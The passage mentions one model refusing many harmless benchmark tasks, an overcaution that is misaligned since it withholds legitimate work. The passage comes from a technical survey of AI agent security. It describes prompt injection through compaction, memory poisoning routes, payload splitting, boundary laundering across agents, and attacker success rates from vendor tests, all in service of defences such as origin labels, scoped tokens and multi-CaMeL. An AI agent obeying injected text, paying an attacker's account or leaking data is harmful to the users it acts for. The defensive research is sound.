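| The code for the ordered list is valid | Replayed or rearranged messages | An old payment request that reappears after Ana has changed her mind |
| The list holds as many messages as the harness has witnessed | Missing messages | A list without Ana's latest cancellation |

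If any check fails, the agent receives an empty permission list and can make no calls. The researchers proved that the gate passes on either exactly the user's messages or nothing, provided the agent can't access the keys and counters. An attacker can therefore block Ana's payment but can't alter the text that authorizes it. The second check also catches the replayed rent request, which the logic of Abadi and colleagues couldn't distinguish from a new one.

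The researchers then re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes:

| Source of the permission list | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Follow-up message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's own messages only | 1 | 26 |
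| Original request | Full transcript, no compaction | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded in the 40 episodes where the agent read a summary and the gate supplied the permissions, though the true success rate could still be as high as 9%. Moving the summary to a tool result did almost as well, so these episodes give little reason to prefer the gate. The stated-payee experiment gives a better reason. In that experiment, the final request alone did not restrict the recipient, but a list based on all the user's messages allowed only the account the user had named. The gate's permissions blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

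Eight adaptive attacks targeted the gate itself, for example by replaying, splicing or omitting messages. In 608 trials, the gate never passed on an attacker's message or an incomplete list. A version without the count accepted lists with missing messages in every trial. The proof covers these attacks, so the trials mainly test whether the researchers implemented the design correctly.

As the text-only bound implies, the gate can't help when Ana lets a document specify the account, as in "pay it the way the notice asks". When GPT-5.5 wrote the list from such a request, the permissions allowed the attacker's account in 4 of 40 cases. The gate also treats anything Ana pastes into the chat as her own words. Progent can revise its list after reading tool results, and these revisions added a payment to the attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions before any compaction. Nobody has yet reported a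 test of the gate in a production harness.

### Files that the agent can edit

Like compaction, stored project instructions can place other text under the user tag. Claude Code reads standing instructions for a project from a file called CLAUDE.md and inserts them into a user message at the start of a session. The agent can often edit that file. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add a line, that line could appear in a later session as if the user had typed it.

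Fei and colleagues compared the gate with a simpler filter, modelled on OpenAI's change to Codex, that accepts every user message except those marked as summaries. The filter and the gate passed on identical text in all 40 episodes run inside a single program. When records went through a file that the agent could write to, the filter accepted replayed and spliced messages, while the gate refused them. The harness needs secret keys and codes only if the agent can write to the place where it keeps the user's messages.

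A user who keeps real permissions in an instruction file would lose them under the gate, because a plain text file doesn't record who wrote each line. Ana would have to enter such permissions through an authenticated channel. The rest of the file could still guide the agent's work.

### Stored permissions that change without an attacker

Long-term memory carries notes from one session to another, and a model usually decides what goes into them. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) measured what happens to permissions in such notes when nobody is attacking. In their benchmark, one model reads a company's records and writes the memory. A second model receives a request and must decide using only that memory. A program that the models can't see tracks who may do what.

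In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then restricts the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing system lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record doesn't change anyone's permissions, but the memory writer adds refreshments to the stored permission. The second model then approves a $6,000 order for refreshments.

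Results depended heavily on how the writer updated the memory. The table shows average results for seven memory writers and two acting models on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks.

| How the writer builds the memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Structured records, from the full history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
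| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

A writer that updates the memory step by step sees only its previous notes and the newest records, so a mistake carries forward. Structured records made errors easier to inspect but more frequent. When the memory wrongly showed a permission, the acting model used that permission in 99.0% of trials. Replacing the memory with a correct one almost eliminated the unauthorized actions, which shows that errors in the memory caused them.

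Periodic rebuilding helped, but only briefly. In a small test on purchasing tasks, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading record and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Telling the writer to record only permissions from an authorized approver had mixed results, reducing unauthorized actions in finance from 45.9% to 11.8% but raising them in cybersecurity from 10.5% to 20.4%.

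Writers with the full history did well, which supports the gate's approach of rereading the original messages each time. However, these histories had at most 18 parts, and rereading everything gets harder as an agent's history grows.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, isolated a different error, in which a stored memory gives a claim authority that its source lacked. They wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source with no authority, such as a third party's report. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained authority. For example, a report about where the user lives was recorded as fact. The remaining combination kept none of the unauthorized claims.

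On average, 26.0% of the unauthorized claims survived in memory. About two-thirds of these, or 17.8% of all the unauthorized claims, survived with too much authority. In a separate condition where writers had to keep the claim, instructing them to preserve the speaker and any endorsement reduced the error from 55.8% to 9.9%. The paper *silence is endorsement* describes a similar loss when components hand work to each other, where a claim of authorization survives without the "(UNVERIFIED)" tag that was beside it.

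Zhan and colleagues also stored an authority label with each memory. A model picked the message that best supported the memory, and ordinary code assigned the label from that message's role tag. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the agent completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without labels. Because the labels depend on role tags, the method would presumably fail on a compaction summary that the harness inserted as a user message.

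### Memory poisoning

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses on purpose. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the injected text is in the transcript. Memory poisoning plants text in an agent's long-term memory, where a single success can affect many later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for outside text to get there:

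- The agent obeys an explicit command to remember something.
- The agent follows a general rule to save whatever seems useful.
- Compaction copies the text into memory.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker added.

Compaction gives an attacker two additional methods. Repeating a claim makes the compactor treat it as important, and lengthening a document can push the transcript over the limit, triggering compaction while the malicious text is still in the transcript.

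Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the malicious text reached memory. When it had, they started a new session with a related question and checked whether the text influenced the agent's answer or action.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later, if stored |
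|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for a common reply such as "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated to survive compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish. For a plausible false fact, that chance is about 0.5% in OpenClaw and 27% in HERMES. The model is the same, so the difference comes from the harness. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves stored memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

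Like the compactors, detectors built for prompt injection often missed attacks that looked like ordinary information. The best of four caught only 43% of these, compared with 84% of attacks with recognizable commands or patterns. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks didn't make any of them reliable on both kinds. The absolute rates may not apply to other agents, since the study used one model and often supplied the malicious text in a labelled block instead of through a real tool call.

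An attacker can also split a payload into fragments that are harmless until compression combines them. Fei and colleagues describe one such attack, Relink (Liu, Zhang and She, 2026). A filter that checks each email on arrival would find nothing to remove. A harness that tracked origins would do better, because under Denning's join rule the assembled sentence carries the labels of all its fragments.

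### Binding authority to origin

Tracking the origin of text in memory requires a label that survives rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to disguise a text's origin. The agent can summarize the text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another.

In Louck's system, the harness assigns each memory an origin when writing it, based on the channel the text came through. Anything derived from untrusted text keeps the untrusted label, even if the agent paraphrased it or a trusted tool returned it. Before a payment, the harness looks for untrusted memories that support the choice of recipient. If it finds any, the payment needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as a company registry and a bank, or a single-use approval from the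 user. The approval names the exact recipient and amount, so nobody can swap the account after Ana agrees.

Louck used a model checker, which explores every state a formal model can reach. It found no unauthorized action in any of the 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. It found violations when origin labels were turned off, and when the rule relied on content or on a record of derivation that rewriting could break. The checker also verified a step that extends the safety result to larger systems, although Louck argued part of that extension by hand.

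Experiments with eight commercial and open models agreed with the proof. Laundered memories led an undefended agent to take the attacker's action 68% of the time. Scoring the content for trustworthiness left the rate at 68%, but tracking derivation reduced it to 47%. With origin labels, none of 576 laundering attempts succeeded, and the agent still carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Louck wrote the versions of the competing defences used in the experiments, but a separate test indicates that bad tuning does not explain the content filter's result. Every threshold that allowed all legitimate actions also let through at least 26% of the attacks.

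The guarantee depends on the initial labels being correct. If an attacker takes over a channel that the harness trusts, the attacker's text arrives with a trusted label, which is why Louck asks for two sources. The rule covers the values in an action but not the decision to act, so it misses implicit flows, such as a payment prompted by a stored threat of eviction. The system also does not stop false memories from distorting the agent's answers.

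*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a related defence that ties provenance to each argument of a tool call, so a trusted memory can't authorize an unrelated value. NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, also stores source labels with memories, but uses them to investigate an action afterwards.

However, a permission with a correct origin can still be out of date. Suppose Ana once allowed payments to a letting agency and later withdrew that permission, but the memory writer failed to record the withdrawal. A check on the permission's origin would still accept it, because it came from Ana. Cerruti and colleagues make this point about origin checks in general, and they tested a design in which the model only reports what changed in each new set of records and ordinary code applies the changes to a permanent log. A withdrawal that reaches the log won't be lost, but the model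 still has to detect it first.

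## Signed delegation between agents: specifications and tests

When Ana's assistant asks another agent for help, it can write "Ana has authorized me to do this", but so can anyone else, including whoever wrote the notice. A signed object is harder to fake because the receiving software can verify it before acting. In Abadi and colleagues' account, a certificate of this kind distinguishes delegation from mere quotation.

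### Tokens that name the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, which a service such as a bank accepts as evidence of permission. These tokens are unrelated to the text tokens a model reads. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another, for example to get a more limited one for a helper.

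The new token can work in two ways. Under impersonation, it identifies only Ana, so the mail server can't tell her assistant from her. Under delegation, it identifies Ana as the person the request is for and the agent as the actor. Each further delegation adds a layer, so the mail sub-agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.search mail.read",
  "exp": 1796083500,
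  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

Here `aud` is the service that may accept the token, `scope` lists what the token permits, and `exp` is its expiry time. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the previous agent.

The mail server must decide using only the top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only", so the server can log the assistant's part but can't use it to decide. In a later draft standard, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that token exchange has no common rules for extending or validating a chain of actors, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that different kinds of token have no consistent way to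 represent a delegated actor. Until services adopt a common format, two of them may interpret the same chain differently.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Token exchange doesn't guarantee that each token permits less than the one before. The authorization server chooses the scope, and Jones and colleagues leave the rules for that choice to each deployment.

Macaroons, a token design that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, make narrowing a property of the token itself. The bank starts with a secret key K and computes a message authentication code, the kind of keyed code that the witnessed-request gate uses. Each restriction then produces a new code from the previous one:

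s₀ = MAC(K, token identifier)

sᵢ = MAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

The token consists of the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest code. To add "only before 3 p.m.", the assistant computes the next code using the current one as the key, without contacting the bank. To remove a restriction, a holder would have to recover an earlier code from a later one, which the function is designed to make infeasible. The bank, which knows K, recomputes the sequence and checks that every restriction holds, so adding "any recipient" can't cancel an earlier "only the landlord's saved account".

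Narrowing a token restricts only the copy the assistant passes on, since the assistant still has the broader one. Anyone who obtains a plain macaroon can use it, and it doesn't record who added each restriction.

### From Ana to the assistant to the mail sub-agent

Suppose that one authorization server covers both Ana's mail and her bank, and that the bank already has her landlord's old account saved as a payee. The chain could look like this:

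| Credential | Who acts | Where it works | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Ana | Mail server and bank | Everything | Until she logs out |
| Assistant's mail token | Assistant, for Ana | Mail server | Searching, reading and sending mail | One hour |
| Assistant's bank token | Assistant, for Ana | Bank | One payment of up to 900 euros to the saved account | One hour |
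| Sub-agent's mail token | Sub-agent, for Ana, after the assistant | Mail server | Searching and reading mail | Five minutes |

The assistant has separate tokens for mail and banking because, as Jones and colleagues explain, a request that lists several services is a request for every scope at every service. An ordinary scope is a short label such as `payments.send`, which is not enough to set the limits on amount and recipient. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests for these finer limits.

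| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| The sub-agent searches for "rent" | The mail server allows it |
| The sub-agent obeys an email that asks it to forward Ana's messages | The mail server refuses, because the token doesn't permit sending |
| The sub-agent presents its token to the bank | The bank refuses, because the token is for the mail server |
| The sub-agent tries to exchange its token for a bank token | The authorization server refuses, provided its policy forbids adding rights |
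| The assistant tries to pay the new account | The bank refuses, because the token permits only the saved account |
| The assistant pays the saved account | The bank allows it |

The payment to the new account fails only because the bank token specifies a recipient. If Ana had approved "payments up to 900 euros", the bank would accept it. The sub-agent has no right to spend money, but its report could still lead the assistant to misuse its own authority, which would make the assistant a confused deputy.

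Withdrawing permission is also harder than it looks in the table. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Ana cancels the assistant's mail token, the sub-agent's token may still work until it expires, which is a good reason to keep its lifetime short.

### What a valid signature proves

If the bank verifies the assistant's token, it knows that the authorization server issued the token unaltered and that the token is meant for this bank, covers the request, and hasn't expired. Many tokens, called bearer tokens, don't prove who is presenting them. NIST warns that anyone who obtains one can use it, and recommends requiring the presenter to prove possession of a secret key.

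None of these checks covers the assistant's reason for acting. Ana signs the grant before anyone opens the mail, so the bank can't tell from the token which notice the assistant read or whether a notice influenced the payment.

A signature also can't settle what a broad grant was meant to cover. Suppose that Ana's grant permits payments of up to 900 euros to anyone. In the logic of "says", the token establishes this much:

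Ana says "the assistant may pay anyone up to 900 euros"

The signed delegation doesn't establish that Ana wanted the rent to go to the new account. The bank can correctly conclude that the assistant was allowed to make the payment even if Ana never asked for it. Narrower grants make such disputes less likely, but whoever writes them has to know the right recipient at the time.

### What the agent protocols require

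The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common way to connect agents to tools. Its developer kits have passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which contains the current rules, makes authorization optional. Web connections that support authorization should follow these rules. Tools that run as local programs and communicate over standard input and output should take their credentials from the computer's environment.

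For connections that do follow the rules, several requirements are strict:

- The client must specify the server for which it wants a token.
- The server must check that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.
- The client must send the token with every request, even within the same session.

The ban on passing tokens along prevents one kind of confused deputy. A mail tool can't take the token it received from Ana's assistant and present it to another service as if Ana had sent the tool there. A related rule in the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog forbids clients from reusing their own credentials with a different authorization server.

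If a token lacks a needed permission, the server should refuse the call and list the permissions the operation requires. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that combines the permissions it previously requested with the missing ones. This avoids repeated interruptions, but an agent's permissions at a server can grow during a task. MCP allows a server to consider a call's arguments when deciding which permissions to require, but doesn't oblige it to. For example, a bank could demand extra permission for a new payee.

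Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for one agent to ask another to do a task. It reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY, which promotes its own identity system for agents, argues that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what should happen when an agent needs authority it doesn't have. This is overstated for MCP, which has a procedure for requesting more permissions. An earlier version of the A2A specification required servers to authenticate every request but left clients to obtain their credentials outside the protocol. Such authentication identifies the calling agent but doesn't establish that Ana wanted the task done.

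### Signed payment mandates

A payment needs tighter limits than most tool calls. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out signed "mandates" for purchases by agents. A Checkout Mandate gives the merchant proof that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate gives the companies handling the money proof that it may pay for them. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the verification.

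If the buyer is present, she approves the final purchase directly. If she isn't, the agent works from an open mandate, which contains limits instead of a finished purchase. Suppose that Ana's landlord collects rent through a letting platform that acts as the merchant:

1. The assistant drafts an open mandate that permits this month's rent and lists the platform as the only allowed merchant.
2. A "Trusted Surface", a screen whose software may not use a language model, shows Ana the draft. Her approval produces a signed mandate that also contains the assistant's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
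3. The platform sends a signed bill. The assistant signs a closed mandate that contains a cryptographic hash of the bill, so nobody can later substitute another one.
4. The platform and the payment companies check the closed mandate against Ana's limits. If their software doesn't recognize a limit, the check fails.
5. They return signed receipts, whether they accept or reject the mandate.

If a thief sends the assistant a bill from a different merchant, the purchase fails at step 4. AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives an even stricter example, which permits one model of gold sneaker in one size, from one shop, for one hour.

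The danger is now in step 1. If the assistant reads the thief's notice before it drafts the mandate, it could list the thief as the allowed merchant, and every later check would enforce the wrong limit. The AP2 specification does not cover how an agent turns a request into a mandate. The Trusted Surface protects Ana by showing her the contents of the mandate rather than a question the assistant composed, but she still has to notice that the merchant is wrong.

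AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This stops an honest agent from buying twice, but a hijacked agent could ignore the rule and buy twice unless one of the payment companies detects the reuse. The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, as when an assistant hands the purchase to a specialist agent.

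### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a standard for any of this. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on subjects including identification, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

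The centre has since released a summary of the comments. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page's title has "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper's had "AI".

*Back to the Future* draws on those comments and gives the clearest indication of NIST's views. It advises giving each agent its own identity, bound to the person or system that operates it, instead of letting it log in with a user's password. It also favours short-lived tokens with narrow scopes, and mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry authorization details along a chain of agents so that rights shrink as they are passed on.

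NIST also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. Ana would face the same problem if her assistant asked her to sign a mandate for every small purchase. The post gives advice but reports no test of how well these measures work for agents.

### Answering "who authorized this payment?"

Tokens and mandates record permission. To reconstruct what happened, an auditor also needs provenance records. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model, from 2013, describes these as a graph of entities (such as documents), activities (such as a search) and agents, which can be people, organizations or programs. Some of its relations fit Ana's payment directly:

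| PROV relation | Example |
|---|---|
| used | The assistant's planning step used the sub-agent's report |
| wasGeneratedBy | The payment order came out of that planning step |
| wasDerivedFrom | The account number in the order came from the notice |
| wasAttributedTo | The request for 900 euros came from Ana |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The sub-agent acted for the assistant, which acted for Ana |

PROV was not designed for language models, and its "used" relation, like an ordinary log, doesn't establish influence. Wang and colleagues extend the idea with nine kinds of relation, some for evidence and some for cause and procedure. They also separate the full graph of a run from a smaller graph that keeps only what supports or contradicts each decision. Two different runs can have the same smaller graph, so an auditor who keeps only that graph can't reconstruct how the agent acted.

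With good records, an audit of the rent payment would go roughly as follows:

1. Find the bank's record of the payment and the token or mandate that came with it.
2. Verify the signature, and check the scope, the expiry time and any withdrawal of permission as they stood at the moment of payment.
3. Follow the chain of actors from the assistant back to Ana.
4. Trace each argument separately. The amount leads to Ana's message. The recipient leads to the sub-agent's report, then to the notice, and finally to the mail server's data on the sender.
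5. Look for any point at which Ana approved that recipient.
6. Rerun the task without the notice, several times, to test whether the notice changed the recipient.

If Ana's grant allowed payments to anyone and she never saw the new number, she authorized the assistant to spend 900 euros but didn't choose this recipient. An audit that stopped at step 3 would report that Ana authorized the payment.

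The answer can be no more reliable than the records, so Wang and colleagues classify traces by how they were produced and how well they are protected against changes. A log that the assistant writes about itself may repeat the assistant's mistake, for example by recording the new account as "provided by user". A log that the harness writes avoids this problem, but someone who controls the harness could still edit it. AP2's receipts are harder to alter unnoticed because other companies sign them and several parties keep copies. They can show what Ana signed and what the merchant charged, but not the email that led her assistant to draft the mandate.

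### Untrusted text that crosses between agents

Delegation also adds a point where provenance can be lost. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that hostile web pages and files could make a group of agents run an attacker's code, even when each agent resisted prompt injection on its own. They called this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agents and tools the system calls.

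Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asking whether hijacking still works when every agent has a defence with a formal guarantee. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, a defence in which the planner never sees tool output. An orchestrator directed the work, a second agent queried the database, and a notification agent could send Slack messages and emails. A user asked the system to summarize some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An entry in the database contained an order to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

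CaMeL worked as intended in the database agent and the orchestrator, whose plans didn't change. The orchestrator then instructed the notification agent to "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and included the summary's text in the instruction. The notification agent treats whatever its parent sends as a request from its user, so its planner trusted the order hidden in the summary and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

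A narrower token would have prevented the email, because a notification agent permitted only to message Julie on Slack could not have sent it. The attacker could still have influenced the text of the Slack message. Signing the messages between agents would not have helped, because the orchestrator did send that instruction and its signature would have been valid.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that the problem affects any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data. Such a system lacks what they call control-flow integrity, meaning that trusted information, such as the user's request, does not always fix the possible sequences of tool calls in advance. If the agent with the tool has a child, it can write the tool's output into the child's instructions. If it has a parent, it can return the output, and the parent can write it into the next instruction. Either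 way, some user request makes an agent's plan depend on untrusted text.

The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to pass results along like this, which is usually the reason for having several agents. It shows that a vulnerable request exists, not that most requests are vulnerable. Running CaMeL in each agent did stop a different attack in all five trials. In that attack, public data tricks a database agent into opening private records.

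### CaMeL between agents

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. In Ana's case, the assistant might call a payment agent like this:

```
payment_agent(
  message="Pay the rent to the account provided",
  variables={"account": account, "amount": 900}
)
```

The payment agent's planner receives the message but not the values, which its program retrieves only at run time. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they pass to the next agent. A hidden instruction in the notice therefore can't reach the payment agent's planner, but blocking a false account number still requires a policy on the recipient, as in single-agent CaMeL. The experiments used no such policies and tested only whether attackers could change the plan.

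To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues converted AgentDojo's 97 tasks into MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version with an orchestrator and two to four specialists in each setting. They ran 949 attacks per model and configuration. Each table cell gives results without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
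|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% → 0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

Separate CaMeL agents already stopped nearly all attacks. Judging from the percentages, about nine got through, all using boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those too, but its task completion rate averaged 8.7 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the gap averaged 3.2 points.

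The benchmark can't show any security benefit for GPT-5.5, because no attack succeeded even without a defence. Multi-CaMeL still lowered the model's task completion by about 21 points. The attacks came from an existing benchmark and didn't target the handover between agents, so an attacker who knew the design of separate CaMeL agents would probably do better than nine successes. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise don't take GPT-5.5's zero as evidence that it would resist stronger attacks.

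The drop in task completion was usually smaller for stronger models. Claude Fable 5's figures understate its ability because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. When refusals are excluded, it completed 91.1% of tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. Most other failures came from CaMeL's usual difficulty with planning before seeing any data.

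In some AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent that couldn't find the data its parent wanted returned something similar, such as records for another period, and the parent carried on without noticing. A mail sub-agent that found no notice for April could likewise return March's. The payment would then be based on the wrong document, even though there was no attack and the labels were correct.

The guarantee has limits. As in CaMeL, untrusted data may still determine which of a plan's existing branches runs, and the interpreter can miss some implicit flows, although the proof assumes it catches them. The design also covers only systems in which each agent has a single parent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely have no single boundary at which the harness could separate instructions from data.

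## Measurements from deployed agents

A benchmark puts injected text in front of the agent every time. In everyday use, most of what an agent reads contains no attack, so the expected number of successful attacks is a product:

successful attacks = n × q × a

Here n is the number of items, such as web pages or emails, that agents read, q is the share of those items that contain an attack, and a is the share of those attacks that work. Developers estimate a by testing their own products, and scans of the web estimate q. The tests and scans described here don't measure n, so they can't show how many attacks have succeeded against real users.

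### Injection tests on Anthropic's products

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety and ability, with each new model. Two from Anthropic give detailed figures on injected instructions: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the injection tests used Fable, the publicly available version.

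In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser tests, each environment contained an attack developed by professional red-teamers, which the model faced ten times. In all tests, the model could reason before acting. Each pair of figures below gives results without safeguards, then with them.

| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
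|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

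The safeguards are mainly probes on the model's activations, which check tool results before the model acts on them. In Fable 5.1's browser test, they also included a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. Together they stopped nearly everything in the browser but made little difference to computer use. (Opus 4.8's rise from seven scenarios to eight comes from a single success in 200 attempts.)

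These results come from tests that Anthropic and Gray Swan designed, not from counts of attacks on customers. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But attackers don't need to choose a single victim, since they can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If 100,000 assistants read the same false notice and 0.1% obeyed it, a thief would collect 100 payments.

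### Why the rates move so much

An attack success rate depends heavily on the strength of the attacker, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. On the same 40 coding scenarios, Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test that goes beyond realistic threats, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test.

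A rate of zero needs the same caution. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts. By May, the existing version of Shade could find no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in more than half of the scenarios with Opus 4.8.

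Fable 5.1's coding figures mostly describe another model, Opus 4.8. The product hands a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier suspects a dangerous cybersecurity request. This happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the first coding test and about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack in these two tests came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 369 and 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker, though, because the classifier had already removed the requests it found suspicious. For a customer, the relevant figure is the success rate across both models, because a successful attack does the same harm whichever model answered.

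Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, so the September figures are for an older one.

### Comparing developers

The best available comparison with other companies' models comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

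| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The ranking is informative, but the test conditions weren't equal. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers but without their defences against injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such defences, so the difference should, if anything, favour the competitors. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because attackers had tailored the attacks to them. This is reasonable, but it means the company publishing the comparison also decided which results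 to include.

Scores also change between editions of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, the rate was 4.8% on an edition with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the newer set of 110, attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

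Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. Guo and colleagues reported a perfect score for OpenAI's trained GPT-5-Mini, but that score came from a fixed set of attacks different from those used to test Fable 5.1. Comparing it with Fable 5.1's 9.26% in coding would therefore not show which company's agent is safer with Ana's money.

### Claims of permission that nobody can check

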